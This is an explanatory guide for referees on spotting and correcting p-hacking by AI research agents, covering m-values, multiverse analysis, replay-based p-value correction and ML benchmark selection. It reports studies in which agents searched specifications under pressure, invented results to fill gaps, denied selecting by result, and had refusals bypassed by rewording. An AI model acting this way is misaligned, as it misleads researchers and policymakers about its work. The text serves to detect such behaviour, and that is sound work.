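Agents often behave well when given ordinary instructions. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions on data from four published papers with null results (*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, 2026). According to Miao and colleagues' summary of that work, standard prompts and prompts that leaned towards an answer shifted the estimates only modestly, while explicit pressure could inflate them. The agents refused some requests to p-hack, but rewording could get around the refusals.

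Bertran and colleagues found much the same in 4,946 runs with four models from 2025. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but encouraging the agents to search for support had a large effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than with the most sceptical prompt. An auditing model that read the full transcripts rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which the prompt encouraged a search, and 21% to 23% of the others. The audit narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. This auditor did better than the reviewers who saw only summaries and passed both sides about equally often. The searches here were cruder, but access to the transcripts probably helped too.

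Pressure can also change the conclusion without changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the immigration question 20 times. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3. The share was similar among the human teams (8 of 72). Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief had no detectable effect on the average estimates or the conclusions.

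That last result need not contradict the persona experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, while the persona experiment used only the estimate an agent chose after a long search. In the first round of that experiment, the personas made almost no difference either.

The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex did so in 5, up from 3.

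The main change was in the verdict rule, which defines in advance what would count as support. One such rule required at least four of six outcomes to have a negative coefficient with p < 0.05. Claude Code wrote a rule into 11 of its 20 plans under neutral instructions and 8 of 20 under pressure. Of the 12 pressured runs without a rule, at least 10 ended with a verdict of support. A referee who checked only the coefficients would have found no errors in them.

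Similar pressure had a worse effect in an experiment on reproducing published results. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents which had correctly reported that an analysis could not be completed made up plausible results when pressured, filling the gaps with numbers from the original paper.

Meta's staff use an AI agent to help with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) says that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Tracing the numbers in the agent's reports would not reveal this, because ordinary code computes all of them. The paper doesn't say how many sessions were affected, and nearly half of all requests simply asked for results.

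Even a short search raises the chance of a false positive. Testing each week of a four-week experiment separately at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95^4 = 19% chance of at least one false positive if the weeks are independent. Testing every seven-day window raises the chance further. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the results were in, and experiments extended because of those results.

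Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, but newer models also behave inconsistently. Gunsilius and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification on the minimum-wage data, while other agents chose specifications by their results and sometimes denied doing so. A referee can therefore learn little from the model's name about whether a particular paper came from a specification search.

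### Signs of a search in the paper

A referee who has only the paper can look for unexplained choices that seem to need a reason. The most familiar example is an odd exclusion, such as a sample limited to people aged 23 to 61, a missing week, or one country left out of an otherwise complete set. Another is an unexplained control variable that appears only in the main table. In either case, the referee can ask for the result without the exclusion or the control variable.

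The reported outcome may also be one of several that were tried. Possible signs are an introduction that discusses employment when the main result concerns hours worked, or a paper that reports one survey question from a block of six. Codebooks for large surveys are usually public, so a referee can look up which other outcomes were available.

The verdict rule, which defines what counts as support, is easy to overlook. If it first appears in the paper's discussion, the authors may have written it to fit the results. In one pressured run, Claude Code declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction, but the effects came from overlapping data and would tend to point the same way even by chance.

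None of these signs proves that a paper came from a search through many analyses, and a paper that did may show none of them. Honest reports also leave out a lot. Balaji and colleagues compared code with prose and could recover about 64% of the decisions from agents' reports and 53% from human teams' reports. Only 7% to 9% of decisions went entirely unmentioned, so many of the unrecovered decisions were probably described too vaguely.

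A paper's claim that its results are robust is not much help unless the paper also shows the alternative analyses. Gao and Xiao checked ten published papers and found that in five of them, the paper's own data did not support an explicit claim of robustness.

### Counting specifications in the run log

A referee can use the log to count the specifications that were tried. A regression that the agent reran after fixing a bug counts once, and a loop over six outcomes counts as six. Suppose the log of a paper on a job-training trial contains 40 regression commands. Twelve are reruns after crashes, which leaves 28. One of those is a loop over six outcomes, so the total is 27 + 6 = 33 specifications.

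How many of the 33 specifications count depends on the instructions the agent received. If the user fixed the question in advance, only the specifications that bear on it count. If there were 12 of these, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%, assuming independent tests. If the user asked the agent to find anything interesting, any of the 33 could have become the headline result, and the chance would be 82%. Both figures are upper limits, since specifications on the same data overlap. The referee needs to see the prompt as well as the log to know which count applies. Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should disclose their prompts as they do code and data.

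A referee can also compare the number of specifications run with the number planned. In the social-science experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues calculated the planned number by multiplying the outcomes in each plan by the measures of immigration. On average, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 specifications but it ran 53, and in one case it ran 107. Codex planned about 19 and ran 18. Extra specifications aren't necessarily a fault, because many are robustness checks. The referee should find out whether the headline result was in the plan and, if not, what the agent had already seen when it added that analysis.

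The count can be too low. An agent that looks at a chart of average outcomes by group learns something about the results without running a regression. A user may also have run the agent ten times and kept one run, and the log of that run would not show the other nine. The referee should ask how many runs there were and whether the authors kept all the logs.

Agents that try many analyses sometimes correct the p-value for the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this does not solve the problem, because the agent chooses which tests to count after seeing the data. A referee should use an independent count of the tests.

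### Running a small multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs all or many defensible specifications and shows the whole spread of results. It covers choices the agent never tried, which a log cannot do. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one.

The referee first uses the paper, the code and the log to list the forks, the points where a competent analyst could have chosen differently. The referee then removes options that don't test the question, are statistically invalid, or duplicate another option. This has to happen before anyone sees an estimate, or the referee has a forking-paths problem too. An agent can then run every remaining combination.

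Suppose the job-training paper reports that training raised employment by 2.1 percentage points, with p = 0.03, in a sample that excludes people under 25. The referee finds two defensible samples, three measures of employment, two sets of controls and two ways to handle missing answers, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The estimate is positive in 21 of them and significant in 5, and all 5 exclude people under 25. The finding depends on that exclusion, so the referee can ask the authors to justify it. If the scheme was open only to people aged 25 or older, the exclusion is right and the 12 specifications that include younger people should not have been counted.

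Five significant results out of 24 could still be luck, because the specifications share most of their data and so tend to give similar results. In a randomised trial, the referee can estimate how often luck would produce such a result by shuffling who received the training and running all 24 again, perhaps 1,000 times. If at least five specifications are significant in the same direction in 110 of the 1,000 shuffles, luck alone would produce such a result 11% of the time.

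Gao and Xiao have automated most of this process, with a separate agent for each step. The first lists the analytic choices, the second judges which options are valid and sets the method of inference, the third runs the resulting specifications, and the fourth reviews the code before anyone reads the results. They applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, and it reproduced the original estimates of all ten. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. Across the papers, 22% to 100% of the valid specifications gave a result in the published direction, and 0% to 78% gave one that was also statistically significant. For six of the ten main conclusions, fewer than 20% of the valid specifications gave a significant result in the published direction.

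These low figures do not show that the papers are wrong. The agents often chose stricter standard errors than the authors had, and a real effect can lose significance under a stricter method. For three papers, the validating agent rejected the option the authors had used for their main result, and specialists would have to judge whether it was right to do so.

The share of specifications that agree can mislead, because one good analysis can outweigh 23 poor ones. The share also depends on which options the referee includes, since adding several weak options for one choice can dilute a sound result. Critics of the method, whom Balaji and colleagues cite, warn that real effects disappear in a multiverse whose specifications are not carefully selected. The method is most useful for finding the choice on which a result depends.

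A smaller version tests only the analysis choices that the paper doesn't state. The referee gives several agents the data and the methods section and lets them make those choices themselves. Bertran and colleagues did this for one of the 29 research teams in the football study. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices didn't matter much in that case.

### The m-value

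The m-value puts a number on how unusual a reported result is. Roughly, it is the probability that a defensible specification would give a result at least as extreme. To compute it, Miao and colleagues take a collection of specifications run on the same data and find the share with results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share:

m = 2 × min(share ≤ t, share ≥ t),

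where t is the reported result, usually as a Z statistic. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks what other data would have given, while an m-value holds the data fixed and asks what other analyses would have given. Doubling makes it two-sided, like most p-values.

In the job-training example, p = 0.03 corresponds to Z = 2.17. If only one other specification in the grid has a higher Z, the share at or above the reported result is 2/24, and m is twice that, or 0.17. With 24 specifications including the reported one, m can't be lower than 0.083. A grid needs more than 40 specifications for m to fall below 0.05, so for a small grid it is better to show the curve.

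Miao and colleagues collected many more analyses with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas (pro, anti and neutral), logged every specification and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The runs cost about $100. The middle 95% of the Z statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative conclusion or a significantly positive one.

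They then computed an m-value for each of 897 specifications that the 42 human teams had reported. If these were typical of the collection, about 45 (5%) would have m below 0.05, but about 121 (13.5%) did. One anti-immigration team had reported Z = −12.2, for which m was 0.03. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had m below 0.05.

The researchers see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. The main objection is that m depends on which paths the agents sample. If agents try a narrower range of methods than people do, ordinary human analyses will land in the tails even if nobody selected them for their results. This concern is realistic because Huang and colleagues found such a narrow range in finance. In the immigration study itself, about 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried. The human teams also reported about 21 specifications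 each on average, so these were not all chosen as headline results. The 13.5% therefore probably overstates selective reporting, though nobody has measured by how much.

When the researchers rebuilt the collection with Codex instead of Claude Code, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of m = 0.05. The collection therefore doesn't just reflect the quirks of one model, but it could still reflect tendencies that both share.

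A low m-value is a reason to ask the authors why they chose their analysis. It isn't evidence that the analysis is wrong, because someone who corrects an error that everyone else has missed will also get an unusual result. It also doesn't correct the p-value, since that requires replaying the agent on altered data. A reported m-value should come with the models, personas and number of runs behind it. The number of runs matters because specifications from the same run resemble one another, so 4,392 specifications from 60 runs carry much less information than 4,392 independent ones.

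### Charting an agent's choices

Once there are hundreds of analyses, the hard part is reading them. A fixed list of possible choices makes the analyses easier to sort but misses some choices. Bertran and colleagues used a list of 21 categories for the football data, and a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted fit none of the categories.

ForkSCOPE uses a language model to extract each decision from the analysis code, merge decisions that do the same thing, and group rival options into forks. Two options belong to the same fork if one analyst could not sensibly use both in a single script. A person settles the doubtful cases. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 agent analyses of the football data and the scripts of 19 human teams, and found 317 forks, of which only 17 were both common and seriously contested. The method for computing standard errors most influenced whether an agent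 declared the hypothesis supported.

ForkSCOPE's viewer hides which option leads to which result so that people judge each option on its merits. A referee can do the same without the software by deciding which options are valid before opening the results. ForkSCOPE needs a large set of analyses of one question, and this football study is its only published test.

Agentic Path Maps show the reader of a single analysis the paths an agent did not take alongside the one it took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 48 people in *Agentic Path Maps*. Each person estimated the answer to a data question, saw an agent's analysis with an extreme result, and then estimated again. People who also saw alternative paths relied less on the extreme result, and their new estimates were closer to the median of all the analyses. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives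 on their own. Showing nine paths was little better than showing three.

A referee without time for a multiverse analysis can ask for three alternative analyses to be reported next to the headline result. The referee should choose them, since authors who have already seen the results could pick three that agree with the headline result.

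## Judging a p-value just below 0.05

Suppose a paper has passed every check so far. Its numbers trace to the right runs, its log shows no search, and its headline result has p = 0.04. A marginal p-value like this, roughly between 0.01 and 0.05, is weaker evidence than most readers think, even if the authors ran only one test. If a research agent chose the test after looking at the data, the evidence is weaker still, and a new method can estimate by how much.

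### How much evidence one p-value gives

A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 favours a real effect by at most 3.7 to 1, far less than the 24 to 1 that p = 0.04 might seem to imply. This limit comes from comparing how often such p-values occur with and without an effect. Without an effect, p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 1% of them fall in this range. With an effect, small p-values are more common, but a strong effect mostly gives p-values far below 0.04. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, showed that at most 3.7% fall between 0.04 and 0.05, whatever the size of the effect.

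Even 3.7 to 1 requires the true effect to have exactly the most favourable size. For a realistic spread of possible sizes the limit is lower. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. For any p below about 0.37, it is at most

1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.

To derive the formula, suppose that with a real effect, p-values have the density ξp^(ξ−1) for some ξ between 0 and 1, so that they are concentrated near zero. Without an effect the density is 1 everywhere, so the Bayes factor is ξp^(ξ−1). This is largest when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives the formula. The bound also holds for many other distributions of p-values concentrated near zero.

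For p = 0.04, the denominator is 2.718 × 0.04 × 3.219 = 0.350, so the data favour an effect by at most 1/0.350, or about 2.9 to 1. Multiplying this by the odds before the study gives the odds after it. If one in ten such hypotheses is true, the odds go from 1:9 to at most 2.9:9, a probability of at most 24%.

| p-value | Maximum odds from the data | Maximum probability of a real effect, if it was 50% before | If it was 10% before |
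|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.04 | 2.9 to 1 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 47% |
| 0.005 | 14 to 1 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 53 to 1 | 98% | 86% |

The usual figures are lower than these maximums. Sellke and his co-authors simulated a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs did nothing. Typically, almost half the trials with p close to 0.05 were of these useless drugs. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) used a different calculation and also found odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of a real effect at p = 0.05, where a naive reader would say 19 to 1.

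An HIV vaccine trial in Thailand shows the difference. Of 16,395 people, 51 in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group caught HIV, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.02. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) calculated the Bayes factor in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*. With the range of effects the trial's planners had expected, the data favoured the vaccine by 4 to 1. Even the most favourable assumption about the effect, however implausible, gives only 8.35 to 1.

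The bound is meant for questions where the effect could be almost exactly zero, such as whether adding steroids to chemotherapy helps. If a trial compares chemotherapy with a new radiation treatment, the two almost certainly differ and the question is which is better, so a p-value just below 0.05 is less misleading. The bound also doesn't depend on sample size, a weakness that *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) tries to fix. With a million observations, any effect large enough to matter would give a p-value far below 0.04, so p = 0.04 may favour the null hypothesis. Agents often analyse very large datasets, so a referee should check the sample size before the p-value.

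### What happens when someone repeats the study

Suppose a study finds an effect at exactly p = 0.05, and the true effect equals the estimate. The estimate is then 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is the threshold for significance. A replication of the same size is equally likely to produce an estimate above or below that threshold, so it has a 50% chance of reaching significance. If the original p-value were 0.005, the chance would be 80%, and at 0.001 it would be 91%.

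These figures are too high because they ignore the sampling error in the original estimate. Allowing for it lowers the 91% to 83%. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) puts the chance of a significant replication after p = 0.001 lower still, at 64%, based on clinical trials in the Cochrane database. For results that only just reach significance, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) concludes that a replication of the same size is three times as likely to miss significance as to reach it.

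The 2015 psychology project fits this pattern. *Adding variances of independent probability distributions to estimate probabilities of replication* (2024) notes that the original p-values averaged 0.028, and only 35 of 97 replications (36%) were significant.

Statisticians disagree about whether modest replication probabilities are a fault of p-values. Stephen Senn, in a letter quoted by Error Statistics' *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025), considered them desirable. If one study settled the result of the next, there would be no point in running the next one. But a modest replication probability is also a reason not to treat a single marginal result as settled, and it makes a failed replication unsurprising.

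### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power inflates significant estimates. Suppose a job-training scheme truly raises employment by 2 percentage points, and the study's standard error is also 2 points. Its power is then 17%. A positive estimate must be at least 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points to be significant, which is 1.96 times the true effect. Significant estimates average about 5 points, two and a half times the true effect. At 80% power, they would exceed the true effect by only about 13% on average.

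*The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) describes how researchers read a literature full of large effects, assume their own effect will be as large, and plan a study too small to detect the real one. An agent that takes its expected effect from published papers will make the same mistake.

A referee can check for this by asking what effect was plausible before the study. Bayarri and colleagues did so for an experiment that tested whether reminding 71 Asian-American students of their Asian identity made them more patient with money. Related effects in earlier work averaged d = 0.26, and the experiment had 19% power to detect an effect of that size. With groups this small, an estimate needs to be about d = 0.47 to reach significance, so a significant estimate would be at least 1.8 times the expected effect. Even 0.26 may be too high,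 because earlier studies also had to be significant to get published.

P-hacking can reduce the exaggeration in published estimates as well as increase it. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes fast p-hacking, such as repeating an experiment until the result is significant, from slow p-hacking, which pushes a result over the threshold through many small choices. If journals publish almost only significant results, slow p-hacking can reduce the average exaggeration, because it adds modest estimates that only just pass. In the paper's model, p-hacking may have reduced the exaggeration by up to 54% in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid. It adds false positives in either case.

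### Patterns across several p-values

A reader can learn little from one marginal p-value about how the authors got it, but can learn a lot from a set of them. A p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. If none of the effects is real, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 20% fall below 0.01 and 20% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effects are real, significant p-values are concentrated near zero. When each study has 80% power, 74% of them fall below 0.01 and only about 3% fall between 0.04 and 0.05.

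Suppose a paper reports four independent experiments, with p-values of 0.032, 0.038, 0.041 and 0.044. At 80% power, about 8% of significant results fall between 0.03 and 0.05, so four significant results would all fall there about once in 25,000 such papers. If there were no real effects, 40% of significant results would fall in that range, and all four would do so only 2.6% of the time. Neither explanation fits well, which suggests that someone kept adjusting each analysis until its p-value fell below 0.05. Slow p-hacking produces this kind of cluster because people tend to stop soon after reaching the threshold. AI agents can produce it too. Gunsilius and colleagues found clear bunching just below 0.05 in the p-values from almost 3,000 runs on the minimum-wage data.

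The method doesn't work on a single result because every explanation allows an occasional p-value of 0.04. Even among well-powered studies of real effects, about one significant result in 30 falls between 0.04 and 0.05. A referee who rejected every such result would reject some good studies without knowing which ones.

The calculation also requires independent results. Six regressions on one dataset give similar p-values even when the analysis is honest, so a referee should take one main result from each experiment and choose it by a rule that ignores the p-values. The blog Replication Index explains a related method, z-curve, which uses the significant z-values in a set to estimate how many of the results would replicate on average.

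### Moving the threshold

Because p = 0.05 is such weak evidence, some researchers have proposed a stricter threshold. Nature's *Weak statistical standards implicated in scientific irreproducibility* (2013) reports a calculation by the statistician Valen Johnson that 17% to 25% of findings at the usual standard are probably false. He recommended a threshold of 0.005. In 2018, 72 researchers proposed the same threshold for claims of new discoveries and suggested calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive".

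The best precedent comes from genetics, where early studies that linked genes to diseases used ordinary thresholds and rarely replicated. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed that one in 100,000 candidate links was real and that its study had 50% power. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was true, which required a p-value threshold of (1/100,000) × 0.5 / 10, or 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 links, and according to Bayarri and colleagues virtually all of them have replicated.

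The main drawback of a 0.005 threshold is that it requires larger samples. A study with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has only 50% power at 0.005, and needs about 70% more participants to restore 80% power. Some critics therefore want researchers to choose and justify a threshold for each study, since missing an effect does more harm in some fields than in others. The Wellcome Trust calculation supports them in a way, because it starts from the odds in one field.

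Other critics would drop thresholds altogether. A result with p = 0.049 gives odds of at most 2.5 to 1 and one with p = 0.051 gives at most 2.4 to 1, yet authors often present the first as a discovery and the second as a failure. This difference in treatment also gives authors a reason to p-hack. But without a threshold set in advance, authors can decide afterwards what counts as support, as Claude Code did under pressure in the immigration experiment.

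For papers by agents, the choice between 0.05 and 0.005 matters less than whether the agent searched for a significant result. An agent that runs 100 independent tests of true null hypotheses has a 39% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.005. A stricter threshold makes the search longer, but a longer search takes an agent very little effort.

### "A trend towards significance"

Authors often describe p = 0.08 as "a trend towards significance", "marginally significant" or "approaching significance". These phrases suggest that the p-value is moving and that more data would take it below 0.05. Suppose a study ends with p = 0.08 and the authors collect the same amount of data again. If there is no effect, the combined result has only a 15% chance of being significant in the same direction. If the true effect equals the first estimate, the chance is 77%. The authors don't know the true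 effect, so they can't predict from the first result whether more data would take the p-value below 0.05.

If authors test at the 5% level, double the sample when the result is not significant, and test again at the same level, their false-positive rate rises to about 8%. A referee who sees an odd final sample size should ask whether anyone tested the data before collection was finished.

Rewording the sentence is usually enough to fix a "trend". The authors can give the estimate and its confidence interval, for example "2.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.5)", and say that the data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. Writing "Training had no effect" would be as wrong as calling the result a trend. The abstract should then not list the result as a finding. An agent may also call the result a "trend" in the results section but drop that word in the abstract,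 so it helps to check both places.

### Correcting for the agent's own choices

Everything above assumes that the authors fixed the test in advance. When an agent chooses the test, false positives can be very common. Four agents produced false-positive rates of 54% to 98% on the jobseeker data. Gunsilius and colleagues published a method in November 2026 that estimates how much the choice of one particular analysis depended on its result and corrects the p-value accordingly.

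Let u be the reported p-value. If the null hypothesis is true and someone fixed the test in advance, the chance of a p-value of u or less is u itself. But the reader only sees this test because the agent selected it, so the relevant chance is the one among datasets on which the agent would have selected it. By Bayes' rule,

P(p ≤ u, given selection) = u × P(selection, given p ≤ u) / P(selection).

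The last fraction is the selection multiplier, which is how much more often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks this favourable than it picks it overall. So

corrected p-value = selection multiplier × reported p-value.

If the agent would have picked the analysis whatever the result, the multiplier is 1 and nothing changes.

The earlier case of teenagers and adults shows that this works. The agent picks whichever group has the smaller p-value, so it picks teenagers half the time overall. When the p-value for teenagers is 0.05 or less, it picks them 97.5% of the time. The multiplier is therefore 0.975/0.5 = 1.95, and a reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which matches the 9.75% false-positive rate found earlier.

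### Replaying the agent

These probabilities are unknown for a real agent, but a researcher can measure them by rerunning the agent on random subsamples of the original dataset, often a tenth of its size. The researcher first runs only the agent's saved analysis program on many subsamples, which is quick, and sorts the subsamples into two piles. The favourable pile contains those where the program gives a p-value at or below the reported one, and the unfavourable pile contains the rest.

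The researcher then resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with one subsample at a time from each pile. The agent does the whole task again without any memory of the first run. When it has finished, it writes down its statistical model and null hypothesis, and only then sees the original description and says whether the two match. If a₁ is the share of matches in the favourable pile and a₀ the share in the unfavourable pile, then

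selection multiplier = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

The p-value in the job-training paper from the previous section was 0.03. Suppose the paper's agent picks the same analysis in 81 of 400 favourable replays (20.25%) and 32 of 400 unfavourable ones (8%). The multiplier is 0.2025 / (0.03 × 0.2025 + 0.97 × 0.08) = 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

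A small multiplier is enough to raise a marginal p-value above 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 stays below 0.05 only if the multiplier is under 1.25, while a p-value of 0.005 does so with any multiplier under 10. A referee can't use a multiplier from another paper, because it depends on the agent, the prompt, the data and the reported p-value.

The subsamples have to look like real datasets. Drawing with replacement would include the same person twice, which an agent might notice. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation no longer matched the data and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the documentation for each subsample.

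### How well the correction works

On 99 simulated jobseeker datasets with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, close to the 5% that a valid test allows. The correction used 640 replays per dataset. To allow for this limited number, the researchers counted a result as significant only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its corrected p-value was below 0.05. The correction typically multiplied the reported p-value by 19, so that p-value had to be below about 0.0026 to remain significant.

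They also took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled the real treatment or invented a fake one, so that there was no effect to find. Across 102 datasets, the agent reported significance 97.1% of the time, and the correction reduced this to 5.9%.

The correction also makes the test miss some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance found the effect in 78.8% of the datasets, but the corrected test was significant in only 49.5%. For a 9.6-point effect, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Some of this loss occurred because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme did not affect.

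On real questions the multipliers were smaller. In the think-tank request about immigration, GPT-6-Luna picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier was 2.42, which raised p from 0.0123 to 0.0299. The p-value therefore stayed below 0.05, even though the agent had plainly chosen the analysis for its result. The analysis had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, so comparing it with other possible analyses would not have revealed the selection.

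The result was closer to the threshold on the minimum-wage data. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper limit was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the stricter test. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the correction raised p from 0.027 to 0.053. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It declined to lead with the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks", and picked the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result was favourable. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but disguising the data changed the multiplier only to 1.01. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed much less restraint on the simulated jobseeker data.

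The researchers also repeated the persona experiment on immigration, after finding errors in a data file and rebuilding it. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents again tended to find what their persona believed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. The earlier finding therefore seems to apply to older models, and a referee should worry more about a request for a striking result than about an agent's assigned opinions.

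### Why the agents' own corrections failed

A correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's, is valid if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every test the agent might have reported, but an agent counts only the tests it ran.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Across those replays it reported 129 distinct analyses, many of them missing from the original 26, and correcting for all of them would have raised the p-value to 1. The agent's list was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee anything, yet the correction still left almost no evidence for a result to which the replay method gave a p-value of 0.053.

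The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. On the simulated data that contained no effects, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant headline results, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent gave the corrected value as its main p-value, and only 7% to 25% of the reports mentioned it in their opening lines. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. A referee should look for a corrected p-value later in the paper and ask why the abstract doesn't use it.

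When there was a real effect, self-correction missed it more often than necessary. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same true effect in 49 simulated datasets. The effect remained significant in 30 of them after the model's own corrections, compared with 39 after a correction for how it had selected that analysis.

### Assumptions and costs

The replay method assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that its code does what it says. These assumptions can fail, as in the benchmark where paper and code often disagreed, so a referee should trace the headline number before trusting a corrected p-value. A stronger model can check the matches, as one did for the minimum-wage data.

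The agent also has to choose in much the same way on a subsample as on the full dataset. This is hard to check, and if it is false, more replays don't help. An effect that is visible in 2,000 people may disappear in 200, and the agent may then choose differently. The data must consist of independent units, such as people, or countries with all their respondents kept together. The current version does not cover time series or neighbouring regions that influence one another.

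The method works only if the agent picks the same analysis in enough replays to measure how often it does so. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, the agent did not pick that analysis in any replay, so the method gave no estimate. This failure is most likely after a vague request such as "find something interesting", when a correction is also most needed.

The method covers only the agent's choices. If a user changed the prompt after seeing a result, or kept the best of several runs, the corrected p-value is still too low.

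Replays are the main expense. The immigration result took 1,000 replays and the minimum-wage result took 3,000. A run in the persona experiment cost $1.68, and at that rate 1,000 replays would cost about $1,700. That is too much for every regression in a paper but reasonable for one headline result that will influence policy. The authors are better placed than the referee to run the replays because they have the exact prompt, model and settings.

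A corrected p-value is still only a p-value. The immigration result's 0.0299 favours a real association by at most 3.5 to 1.

### How many significant findings are true

The effect of all this on a whole literature is easy to calculate. Take the earlier example of a field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Bayarri and colleagues write the calculation as odds:

odds that a significant finding is true = prior odds × power / false-positive rate.

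With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, that is (1/9) × (0.80/0.05) = 1.78, so 64% of the field's significant findings are true.

Now suppose that agents choose the analyses and have a false-positive rate of 54%, the lowest of the four. The 900 false hypotheses produce 486 significant findings. Even if the agents detect all 100 true effects, only 17% of the 586 significant findings are true. At GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate of 98%, the share is at most 10%. The share would be higher in a field that gave its agents narrower tasks.

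With the replay correction, the false-positive rate returns to about 5%. At the 49.5% power measured for the smaller employment effect, the field gets about 50 true findings and 45 false ones. It finds fewer real effects than with tests fixed in advance, but 52% of its significant results are true, about three times the 17% without the correction. Larger samples alone would not achieve this, because the 17% was already calculated with perfect power.

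## Checking machine-learning experiments: seeds, benchmarks and selected runs

Many papers by research agents report benchmark scores without p-values, for example that a new method scored 62.3% where an older one scored 60%. The agent may have tried several runs and reported only the best, and a referee can easily miss this because few readers expect benchmark scores to be corrected for selection.

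A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a baseline is the existing method that a new method has to beat. Researchers usually split the data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and score the chosen version once on the test set. The test score is a fair estimate only if it played no part in choosing the version. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines, for example, a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so the same code gives a somewhat different score with another seed. Reporting only the best of ten seeds is p-hacking, even if no p-value is reported.

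### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. Language models' training data probably covers every public benchmark, so the researchers invented a task. A classifier must decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

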